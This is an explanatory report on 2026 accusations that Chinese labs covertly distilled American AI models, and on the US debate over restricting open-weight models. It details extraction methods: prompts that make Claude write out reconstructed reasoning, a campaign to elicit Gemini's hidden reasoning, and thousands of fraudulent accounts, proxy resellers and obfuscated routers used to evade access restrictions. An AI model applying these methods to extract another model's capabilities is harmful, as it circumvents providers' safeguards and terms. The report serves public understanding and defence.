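# Distillation Accusations against Chinese AI Labs and the 2026 US Debate over Restricting Open-Weight Models

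## Background: closed models, open weights and the quarrel over distillation

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely do it with their own models. In 2026 the United States government accused Chinese companies of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, which the models' owners forbid. Several of the accused companies publish their own models for anyone to download, and a growing number of American businesses run them because they cost little. Officials and members of Congress came to treat the accusation as a reason to restrict Chinese models inside the United States. A coalition led by the chipmaker Nvidia and Microsoft publicly argued against "premature restrictions".

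### Closed and open-weight models

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called weights, determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's output. The program that runs the weights is short by comparison, and much of it is public, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

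The owner of a closed model keeps its weights private. People use OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude through a website or an app, and software reaches the same models through an API, a paid interface that takes in a request and returns an answer. Owners earn money from subscriptions, licences and fees per token (a fragment of a word, the industry's billing unit), according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). They also keep control after release, and can close an account, change the model or withdraw it. In 2026 the US government briefly suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds, according to Nolan's *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Such an order can work only when every request passes through servers that the owner or its partners control.

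The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file containing its weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and train it further on their own data, a step called fine-tuning. Journalists and analysts often call these models "open-source", though a developer can publish weights and still keep its training data and code private. Open weights can also come with conditions. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) noted in a report written with the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

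A developer cannot take back a published model. It can delete its own download page, but copies on other people's machines keep working without any contact with the developer. Users also fine-tune downloaded models, merge them with others, compress them or train new models on their outputs, and the resulting derivative models may carry new names. The House Homeland Security Committee says a model "can be downloaded once, adapted, renamed" and then passed into products that do not disclose where it came from. The committee compares such models to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. Physical equipment is easier to find than a renamed model. A government that objects to an open-weight model after its release can put pressure on the people who host or use it, but the model stays in circulation.

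### Distillation, at home and from a rival

Suppose a company has a large model that summarises recorded phone calls well but needs a data centre to run, and it wants the same feature on a phone. It feeds the large model, the teacher, many thousands of call transcripts and stores the summaries. It then trains a much smaller model, the student, to produce the same summary from the same transcript. The student learns only from the teacher's answers, not from the teacher's original training data. With enough answers, it can do this one job nearly as well at a fraction of the running cost. Nobody objects to this, because the company owns both models. *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025) notes that distillation is commonly used to fit models onto phones and other limited devices.

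When the teacher belongs to a competitor, the training procedure hardly changes, but the student's maker can no longer inspect the teacher's internals or query it freely. It has to collect answers through the app or the API like any other customer, and against the owner's rules. OpenAI's terms of use at the end of 2024, for example, barred customers from using its output to develop competing models and from extracting data by automated means. A lab that wants millions of answers under those terms has to hide either who is asking or what the answers are for. The White House calls the large-scale distillation of a closed model through disguised or forbidden access "adversarial distillation"; a more neutral name is covert distillation.

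The economic complaint is that the teacher model's owner paid for the research, the failed experiments and the computing power, while the student model's maker gets some of the result for the price of the queries. *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic accepts that distillation can be a legitimate training method, but objects when competitors use it to acquire capabilities faster and more cheaply than they could develop them. Nobody outside the labs can easily see how much the student's maker gains this way, and much of the policy argument depends on it.

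### DeepSeek and the first accusations

The quarrel began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. Before answering, R1 wrote out a reasoning trace, in which it worked step by step, trying and checking different approaches. Very few models could do this at the time. The best known was OpenAI's o1, whose full version had come out about a month earlier. R1 competed with American systems at a fraction of their cost, and US markets fell.

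Within days Bloomberg reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's outputs without authorisation. On 28 January David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had "distilled the knowledge out of OpenAI's models". *DeepSeek suspected of ripping off OpenAI models* reports that when asked whether intellectual property theft was involved, he said only "It's possible". OpenAI said that Chinese companies and others were "constantly" trying to distil American models, but it declined to give Nolan any details about DeepSeek. O'Brien and Chan (2025) noted in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* that neither Sacks nor OpenAI had disclosed anything specific.

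OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from users, so a rival could not have copied them directly. Nolan suggested that the visible answers, which also proceeded in steps, might have been enough to help train a competitor. He added that OpenAI would struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without access to DeepSeek's internal data. Some observers had little sympathy for OpenAI. 404 Media's *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data* pointed out that OpenAI had built its own models on other people's writing without asking them.

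In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further than Sacks, finding it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used "unlawful model distillation techniques". The committee said DeepSeek staff had worked under aliases and bought dozens of accounts through international banking channels that hid who was paying. OpenAI had written to the committee that DeepSeek employees got around its safeguards to extract reasoning from its models, which they also used to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. OpenAI added that R1's reasoning structures and turns of phrase resembled those of its own models.

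Resemblance to ChatGPT is weak evidence by itself, because by 2025 the web held a lot of ChatGPT-generated text, and any model trained on web pages would pick up some of its patterns. Claims about accounts and payments are stronger, since a company can check them against its own logs. But the committee published neither the logs nor the full letter, and it relied on what American AI companies, DeepSeek's competitors, had told it. Its argument also did not show that the conduct was "unlawful", because the rule it quoted in support was OpenAI's terms of use, and breaking a contract is not the same as breaking a statute.

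### Why the two disputes became one

A company can distil a rival's model without publishing open weights, and vice versa, but the Chinese companies accused of distillation are also known for their open models. The Select Committee was already treating the two issues together in April 2025, when it recommended security standards to protect American models against distillation. It also recommended a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models, to counter what it saw as a Chinese strategy of winning market share with cheap open models.

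The overlap has since become large. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of distilling Claude, and the labs it has named include Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. By September, Kimi accounted for 61 per cent of American enterprises' spending on open models and DeepSeek for 15 per cent, according to survey figures reported by 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Chinese models together accounted for 89 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for Meta's Llama, the most popular American open model.

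So a member of Congress who believes that Moonshot copied Claude can also believe that American businesses are rewarding the copying, and that they are drawn by a price that is low because someone else paid for the research. The House Homeland Security Committee wrote that Beijing "is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". Others question how much of the progress distillation explains. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that the success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources. O'Brien observed that American companies also build on Chinese models. Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, has acknowledged building a product on one of Moonshot's.

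### How much American businesses use Chinese models

Price is the main attraction of Chinese models. Lindy, an American startup, moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek-V4 in 2026. In an interview carried by Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), its chief executive, Flo Crivello, said that Lindy's Anthropic bills had exceeded its payroll and that the Chinese model was "just 10x cheaper". The saving can be smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* put the price of Kimi K3 at 40 per cent less than that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, though Kimi K3 ranked higher in one widely watched comparison.

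Customisation also matters, particularly to firms with their own specialised data. Thomson Reuters adapted Alibaba's Qwen for document-review work that had previously run on Claude, and the legal technology company Harvey trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3, as Nolan reported. Both are derivative models, and a lawyer using either might not know that a Chinese lab made the original.

Estimates of the total use of Chinese models vary enormously, and the highest come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch among hundreds of models. Human Progress' *Chinese AI models are gaining ground with US companies* quotes CNBC figures showing that Chinese models handled 4.5 per cent of the tokens US companies used there in the first half of 2025 and more than 30 per cent in every week from 8 February 2026. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*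 (2026) put the share at roughly 60 per cent by late July. Token counts in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) imply a share of about 53 per cent among users worldwide in the week to 22 November. But OpenRouter carries only a small part of the world's AI traffic, and developers who choose a service built for switching are probably more sensitive to price than most.

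Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), however, puts open models of all nationalities at 19 per cent of usage across the enterprise market, up from 11 per cent a year earlier, and at only 4 per cent of spending. Menlo, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, drew on a September survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. The gap between usage and spending is mostly due to price. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70, according to 岳, and at those prices 19 per cent of the tokens would cost about 4 per cent of the money. If Chinese models' share of open-model usage is close to their share of open-model spending, they handle roughly a sixth of the tokens American enterprises use. This inference is rough, but it is probably a better guide than the OpenRouter figure.

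Even this may be too low, because a company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers pays the developer nothing. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Both companies told congressional investigators that they had paid no Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its models, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

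The leading American labs had not yet lost much business to open and Chinese models by the summer. In July, the payments company Ramp found that 6.1 per cent of its customers that spend on AI were paying for platforms that serve these models, up from 4.5 per cent in January. That same month, 43.5 per cent of businesses were paying Anthropic and 39.7 per cent were paying OpenAI. Nolan reports that Ramp's economist found no drop in spending on either.

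### The course of 2026

- **February:** OpenAI, in a letter to US lawmakers, and Anthropic, in a public statement, accuse Chinese labs of distilling their models.
- **23 April:** Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issues the memorandum known as NSTM-4, which alleges "industrial-scale" distillation by entities based mainly in China.
- **July:** Moonshot unveils Kimi K3 on the 16th. The following week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatens sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property, and on the 24th the coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft publishes its open letter.
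- **September:** The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issue a joint advisory.
- **20 November:** The two House committees publish their report on American companies' use of Chinese models.

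## How a closed model is distilled through its API

Access to a model's API is now enough to try to clone some of its capabilities, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). A lab can therefore attempt covert distillation without breaking into the developer's computers, as anyone seeking a company's trade secrets once had to. Most of the skill lies in choosing what to ask the model and which answers to keep.

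### Building the training set

The lab first chooses what to copy. A model learns language and general facts in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from trillions of tokens of text. Buying that much text through a competitor's API would be prohibitively expensive. API outputs are more useful for post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions, reason, write code and use tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning (planning and carrying out a task over many steps).

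The lab next needs thousands of different prompts that exercise the same skill, but it does not have to write them all by hand. *Lecture 7* of the RLHF Book's course on post-training explains that developers now use output from other language models at every step of post-training, including to write new prompts from a few seed examples. So a teacher model can supply questions as well as answers. Anthropic says some of the traffic it caught was meant to produce tens of thousands of unique tasks, which a lab could then use to train its own model by trial and error.

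A single prompt of this kind can look harmless. Anthropic's published example, which any business might send, tells Claude it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights grounded in real data, with the reasoning shown. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The lab then collects the answers, along with the reasoning traces if it can get them. If the answer to a maths problem is 42, the number alone gives the student model almost nothing to imitate. A 2,000-token trace shows how to set the problem up, where to check the work and when to abandon a bad approach, which also helps with other problems. This is why companies such as OpenAI and Google hide the raw traces or show users only a summary. Distillers respond by asking the model to write out its reasoning in the visible answer. According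 to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. This reconstructed reasoning may not match how Claude reached the response, but that hardly matters for training as long as the steps lead soundly from the question to the answer.

Finally, the lab filters what it has collected, because a student model copies its teacher's mistakes too. The lab can check some answers automatically by running the code or comparing the final number with a known solution. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) trained small models to operate websites and kept only the teacher runs that completed the task. When no automatic check exists, a lab can ask the same question several times and keep the answers that agree. A team at Guizhou Minzu University did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, according to Sunny Cheung's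 *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Researchers at Xidian University generated eight responses to each question with OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand.

### Training the student

A language model writes one token at a time. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and then picks one. If the text so far is "Take the tablets with", the teacher might give "food" a probability of 0.7, "water" 0.2 and "milk" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

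A developer that owns both models can train the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) writes for a single position as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v=1}^{V}p_v\,(\log p_v-\log q_v)$$

Here $p_v$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$, $q_v$ is the student's, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models agree. In the example it is about 0.085 (with natural logarithms). Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average divergence over all positions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often flatten both sets of probabilities before comparing them, so that the student also learns the teacher's relative probabilities for unlikely tokens.

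APIs rarely return these probabilities. Most frontier models do not expose even the raw scores behind them, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The method also requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, as Ishmam and Marino note, but models from different companies often divide it differently.

That leaves the text itself. The distiller treats each token the teacher wrote as the correct one and trains the student to make it more probable, by minimising

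$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log q_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the teacher's token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything the teacher wrote before it, and $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the likelihood of the teacher's text. It is also exactly how developers fine-tune a model on answers written by people, so a lab needs no special software for it. *SODA* (2026) calls it the de facto baseline for distilling models whose probabilities are out of reach. If the teacher happened to write "food", the student's loss at that position is −log 0.5, or 0.69, and nothing in the data tells the student that "water" would also have been acceptable.

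The two objectives have the same best solution, a student whose probabilities equal the teacher's, provided that the API samples from those probabilities unaltered. If the teacher completes the same sentence many times, it will write "water" in about a fifth of the completions, and the student's average loss will settle at about 0.887. This is the KL divergence of 0.085 plus 0.802, a constant that depends only on the teacher's probabilities. The student can therefore lower its average loss only by lowering the KL divergence. Sampled text gives a noisy estimate of the teacher's probabilities, but a distiller can reduce the noise by collecting more text. Keeping the probabilities private therefore makes copying slower and more expensive but does not prevent it.

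Another weakness of imitation is that the student sees only the situations the teacher got into, which more text of the same kind does not fix. When the student works alone, a small mistake can take it to a web page or an error message that its training never covered, and more mistakes follow. Ishmam and Marino let the student attempt each task, then gave its failures to the teacher, which located the first mistake and rewrote the steps from there on in the student's own style. On a test of web navigation, this method beat plain imitation and the other methods they tried by roughly 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points, and it used only the teacher's text.

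### The teacher as grader

A closed model can also help to train a rival by marking its work. In reinforcement learning, the student writes several answers to a question, something scores them, and training makes the better answers more probable. Suppose four answers receive 9, 6, 5 and 4 points out of 10, for an average of 6. Training then pushes the student towards the first answer, which scored 3 points above the average, and away from the last two. Formally, the student's weights change so as to maximise the expected score

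$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. When the task is a sum or a program, a computer can work out the score by checking the result. An essay or a piece of advice needs judgement, and human judges are slow and expensive. A strong model can stand in for them if the prompt includes a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached.

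Anthropic reported that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. In its account of OpenAI's February memo, Reuters defined distillation as having an established model evaluate a newer model's answers (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026, *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*). That definition is too narrow, since most published work trains on the teacher's text. But grading does make the volume of traffic harder to interpret, because a score may be a single token long. A few hundred thousand grades could shape a model's behaviour while adding very little to the count of tokens it took from its teacher.

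### What three companies disclosed in February 2026

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published accusations between 12 and 23 February. Anthropic's were the most detailed. The company said that the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Anthropic's grounds for attribution |
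|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading against rubrics; censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers; shared payment methods and coordinated timing |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
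| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use, coordination of tools | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek, the company at the centre of the 2025 accusations, accounted for less than 1 per cent. Anthropic could observe MiniMax's campaign best because it detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

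Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in all three attributions and said that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. Its case is stronger on who controlled the accounts than on what the labs did with the answers, because Anthropic could see the requests but not the training runs. Some of the 13 million coding exchanges could have come from engineers using a rival's model to write code or testing it against their own. Such engineers might also switch to a newer model on the day it came out. Anthropic says the volume, repetition and narrow focus of the requests looked nothing like normal use. That is plausible at this scale, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic did not publish its logs.

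None of the three labs had responded when TechInformed covered the story. Erik Cambria, a professor of AI at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNBC that the line between legitimate use and exploitation is "often blurry". Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, suggested to Rest of World that the timing might have more to do with the debate over chip exports. Anthropic did use its post to argue for export controls, which is a reason to read its interpretation with care but no particular reason to doubt the counts.

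OpenAI made its accusations in a memo of 12 February to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. According to The News, the memo said that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, using "obfuscated third-party routers" to mask where requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that the memo also mentioned unauthorised resellers. These passages describe DeepSeek's alleged methods but not how much data it allegedly collected, so they are hard to compare with Anthropic's figures.

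Google's report, published the same day, describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model output its full reasoning. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning traces. Google did not say which country the campaign came from, and it attributed extraction attempts in general to companies and researchers around the world. Yusuf Mahmood nevertheless cited the report in written testimony to the Select Committee as evidence that American companies had accused Chinese ones.

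In a further accusation in June, Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global (2026).

### Proxy resellers

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Would-be customers can instead use a proxy reseller, which sells access through accounts it controls. The reseller passes each customer's request to the model and returns the answer, so the model's owner sees the reseller's account, not the customer. Caixin Global reports that people in the Chinese trade call these businesses "transfer stations".

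Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another took its place.

Much of the demand for resold API access has nothing to do with distillation. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) attributes this market to regional restrictions and to prices that individual researchers and students struggle to pay. Many papers at the leading AI conferences come from places where the official APIs are unavailable, including China, and researchers there need access to the models that everyone else is testing. Resale breaks the model owners' terms whoever the customer is, so a request that arrives through a reseller is evidence that somebody got around a restriction. Linking the request to a particular lab, or to the training of a rival model, requires further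 evidence, such as the metadata that Anthropic says it found.

Some resellers also cheat their customers by misstating which model they are serving, the problem *Real Money, Fake Models* is named after. A lab that believed it was buying Claude's answers might instead train on those of a cheaper model.

### What Chinese papers and patents describe

Chinese researchers have often published their methods, which provides better evidence of what happens to the answers. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The resulting report, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes distillation spreading from academic experiments into industry, where companies now build software to automate it and employ specialists to prepare the training data.

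In one of the clearest examples, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with the smaller GPT-4o mini. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In February 2026 researchers from the same university and Meituan, a food-delivery company, described using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

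These projects are much smaller than the campaigns Anthropic alleged. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges would be about 1,200 times the number of examples in the Shanghai dataset. The papers also name their teacher models, which a covert operation would be unlikely to do. They show that the technique is familiar and widespread in China, but they do not confirm any of the February accusations. An April 2025 paper by Alibaba researchers comes closest to an admission by an accused company. It describes using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese, which the researchers refined, scored and used to train smaller Qwen models. Reuters found that the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but does not tell companies to distil American models.

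An earlier Reuters report, from July, looked at the armed forces, drawing on more than 80 papers and patents, over 60 of which Cheung had analysed. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), researchers in Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army wanted a tool to summarise software code but could not trust an outside model with classified material. They had GPT-3.5 write summaries of code, then used them to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. Reuters describes the unit as one for military intelligence and cyber-warfare, while Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate data for a model that classifies text for social media monitoring.

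The July report doesn't identify an American teacher model in every case. Two of the most striking cases are a model that helps drones navigate and find targets and another that recognises targets at sea. The report describes both simply as distillation, without mentioning whose model was the teacher. Shrinking a model to fit on a drone is ordinary engineering, like shrinking one to fit on a phone. The American models named in the report were also modest. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model in its family. Cheung argues that these cases understate the problem, because Chinese military journals publish work one to two years after the researchers finish it. That may be right, but it is a guess about work that outsiders haven't seen.

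### What the queries cost

Anthropic counted exchanges and not tokens, so any estimate of the bill has to rest on assumptions. Take MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, and assume that Claude wrote 2,000 tokens in each and that the price was $15 per million output tokens:

$$13{,}000{,}000\times 2{,}000=26\text{ billion tokens}$$

$$26{,}000\text{ million tokens}\times\$15\text{ per million}=\$390{,}000$$

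This leaves out the charge for input text, which can be considerable in agentic work, where each request may carry a long record of earlier steps. If every exchange also included 20,000 input tokens at $3 per million, that would add $780,000 and bring the total to about $1.2 million. A reseller's discount would lower that total.

Both figures are small compared with the cost of building a leading model. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 estimated that the computing used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $78 million. The $390,000 is 0.5 per cent of that, and the larger total is 1.5 per cent. Counting salaries and failed experiments would make both percentages smaller, and the largest models since then have cost more.

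But the comparison overstates the savings from distillation, because a lab that distils Claude still has to pay for its own pretraining, chips and staff. DeepSeek reported pretraining its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 26 billion tokens in the example are less than 0.2 per cent of that, and buying all 14.8 trillion from an API at $15 per million would cost $222 million, more than the estimate for GPT-4. The few hundred thousand dollars a lab spends on the API buys worked examples for the last stage of training, in the skills where its own model is weakest.

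## How much a student model gains from distillation

The case for restrictions is strong if outputs from American models explain most of the Chinese labs' progress, because cutting off the supply would then slow those labs down. If the labs would have made the same progress anyway, restrictions would achieve little and considerably burden American users. Nobody outside the labs has directly measured how much these outputs contributed, but researchers have measured how much smaller models gain from a teacher's outputs, and the gains have grown since 2023.

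### From copying style to copying reasoning

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters (weights) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on tests of factual knowledge, academic subjects and coding, the imitators did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse. In one example, about a machine-learning algorithm, the best imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong, which raters without specialist knowledge could easily miss.

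Two other results from the study have held up better. Starting from a larger base model raised scores far more than adding imitation data did. Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task also worked. After training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia, the models came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on similar questions.

Distillers have since moved from short chat answers to long reasoning traces. The RLHF Book lists 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens for Stanford's 2023 Alpaca dataset, or fewer than 200 tokens per prompt. For OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, it lists 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt.

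Even a small set of long reasoning traces can help a student model a great deal. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews research in which small, high-quality sets were often sufficient. In one study it cites, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected reasoning traces from Google's Gemini for 1,000 questions and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, from 8 of 30 problems to 15.

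*The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on outputs from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to separate the value of the reasoning from that of the answers. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the model scored 0.8 per cent before this training, 3.4 per cent after training on questions and final answers, and between 52 and 55 per cent after training on reasoning traces. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, it scored 11.3 per cent after training on answers alone and between 12.1 and 16.3 per cent after training on traces. The GSM8K gain is less impressive than it looks, because the starting score of 0.8 per cent probably means that the base model was not producing answers in the expected form. Meta reports about 78 per cent for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The traces may mostly have taught the student to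 use an ability it already had.

Training on a teacher's reasoning also helps with practical tasks. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a student model trained to operate websites completed 41.5 per cent of the tasks in a standard test when its training data included the teacher's reasoning, and 33.6 per cent when it did not. Cutting off each passage of reasoning at 500 characters lowered the score to 31.0 per cent, worse than leaving the reasoning out. A model owner who wants to make its outputs less useful to distillers may therefore do better to truncate the reasoning than to hide it. Summarising the reasoning protects less, since students in *The Distillation Game* still learned something from summaries.

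In the best-documented case, DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples generated with its own R1. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that this required around 4 billion tokens of data and gives the scores below. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. "Active" parameters are those a model uses for any one token.

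| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen by reinforcement learning alone, without R1's traces. That version scored 47.0 per cent on AIME and 40.2 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, while the distilled version scored 72.6 and 57.2 per cent. For a model of that size, distillation from a strong teacher worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

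### What limits the gain

The student's size is the most visible limit on what it gains. On AIME, the smallest student scores little more than a third of what R1 does, and Epoch AI would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. The student's earlier training also matters. DeepSeek's two smallest students were built from Qwen models that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, which helps to explain why their MATH scores stayed so high.

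Fine-tuning mainly improves a model on what its training prompts cover, as Gudibande and colleagues showed with a narrow set of Wikipedia questions. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo 3 models at the Allen Institute for AI, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that good prompts are now often the hardest part to get. He thinks distillation helps most when a lab moves into a field where it has little data of its own, and gives the example of a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead.

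A stronger teacher model does not always produce a better student. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* reviews research finding that small students can fail to learn from traces that are too complex for them and can pick up a particular teacher's flaws. Lambert reports that open projects have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. He wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, in February 2026 that some teachers make the student worse (*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*). A lab therefore has to experiment before it gets much from a collection of Claude transcripts.

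For a lab near the frontier, the most important limit of distillation is that it cannot replace reinforcement learning, in which the model has to learn from its own attempts. Traces from another model can prepare it for this stage. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the large gains in ability come from reinforcement learning and that distilled data mostly serves as a starting point.

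A starting point can still be worth a lot. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and solves it with probability $p$ on each attempt. The chance that it succeeds at least once, and so has something to learn from, is

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

If $p$ is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 1.6 per cent, and almost all the computing is wasted. If training on distilled traces first raises $p$ to 1 in 10, the chance is 81 per cent. A lab without such traces can also reach 1 in 10 by making more attempts and training on the few that succeed, but at 1 in 1,000 it would need nearly 700 attempts per problem for an even chance of at least one success. Distillation therefore saves computing power, which Chinese labs are short of because of American export controls.

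DeepSeek has shown that a large model can learn to reason without first being trained on reasoning examples. It trained R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, and R1-Zero scored 71.0 per cent on AIME, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. The evidence is somewhat uncertain because the base model was trained on text from a web that already contained AI-generated material. The Zyphra researcher raises a similar doubt about a recent Microsoft model, whose makers say it learned to reason from scratch. Still, R1-Zero makes it hard to argue that a Chinese lab could not build a reasoning model without an American teacher model. R1-Zero was inefficient and, in the post's words, "slightly wonky".

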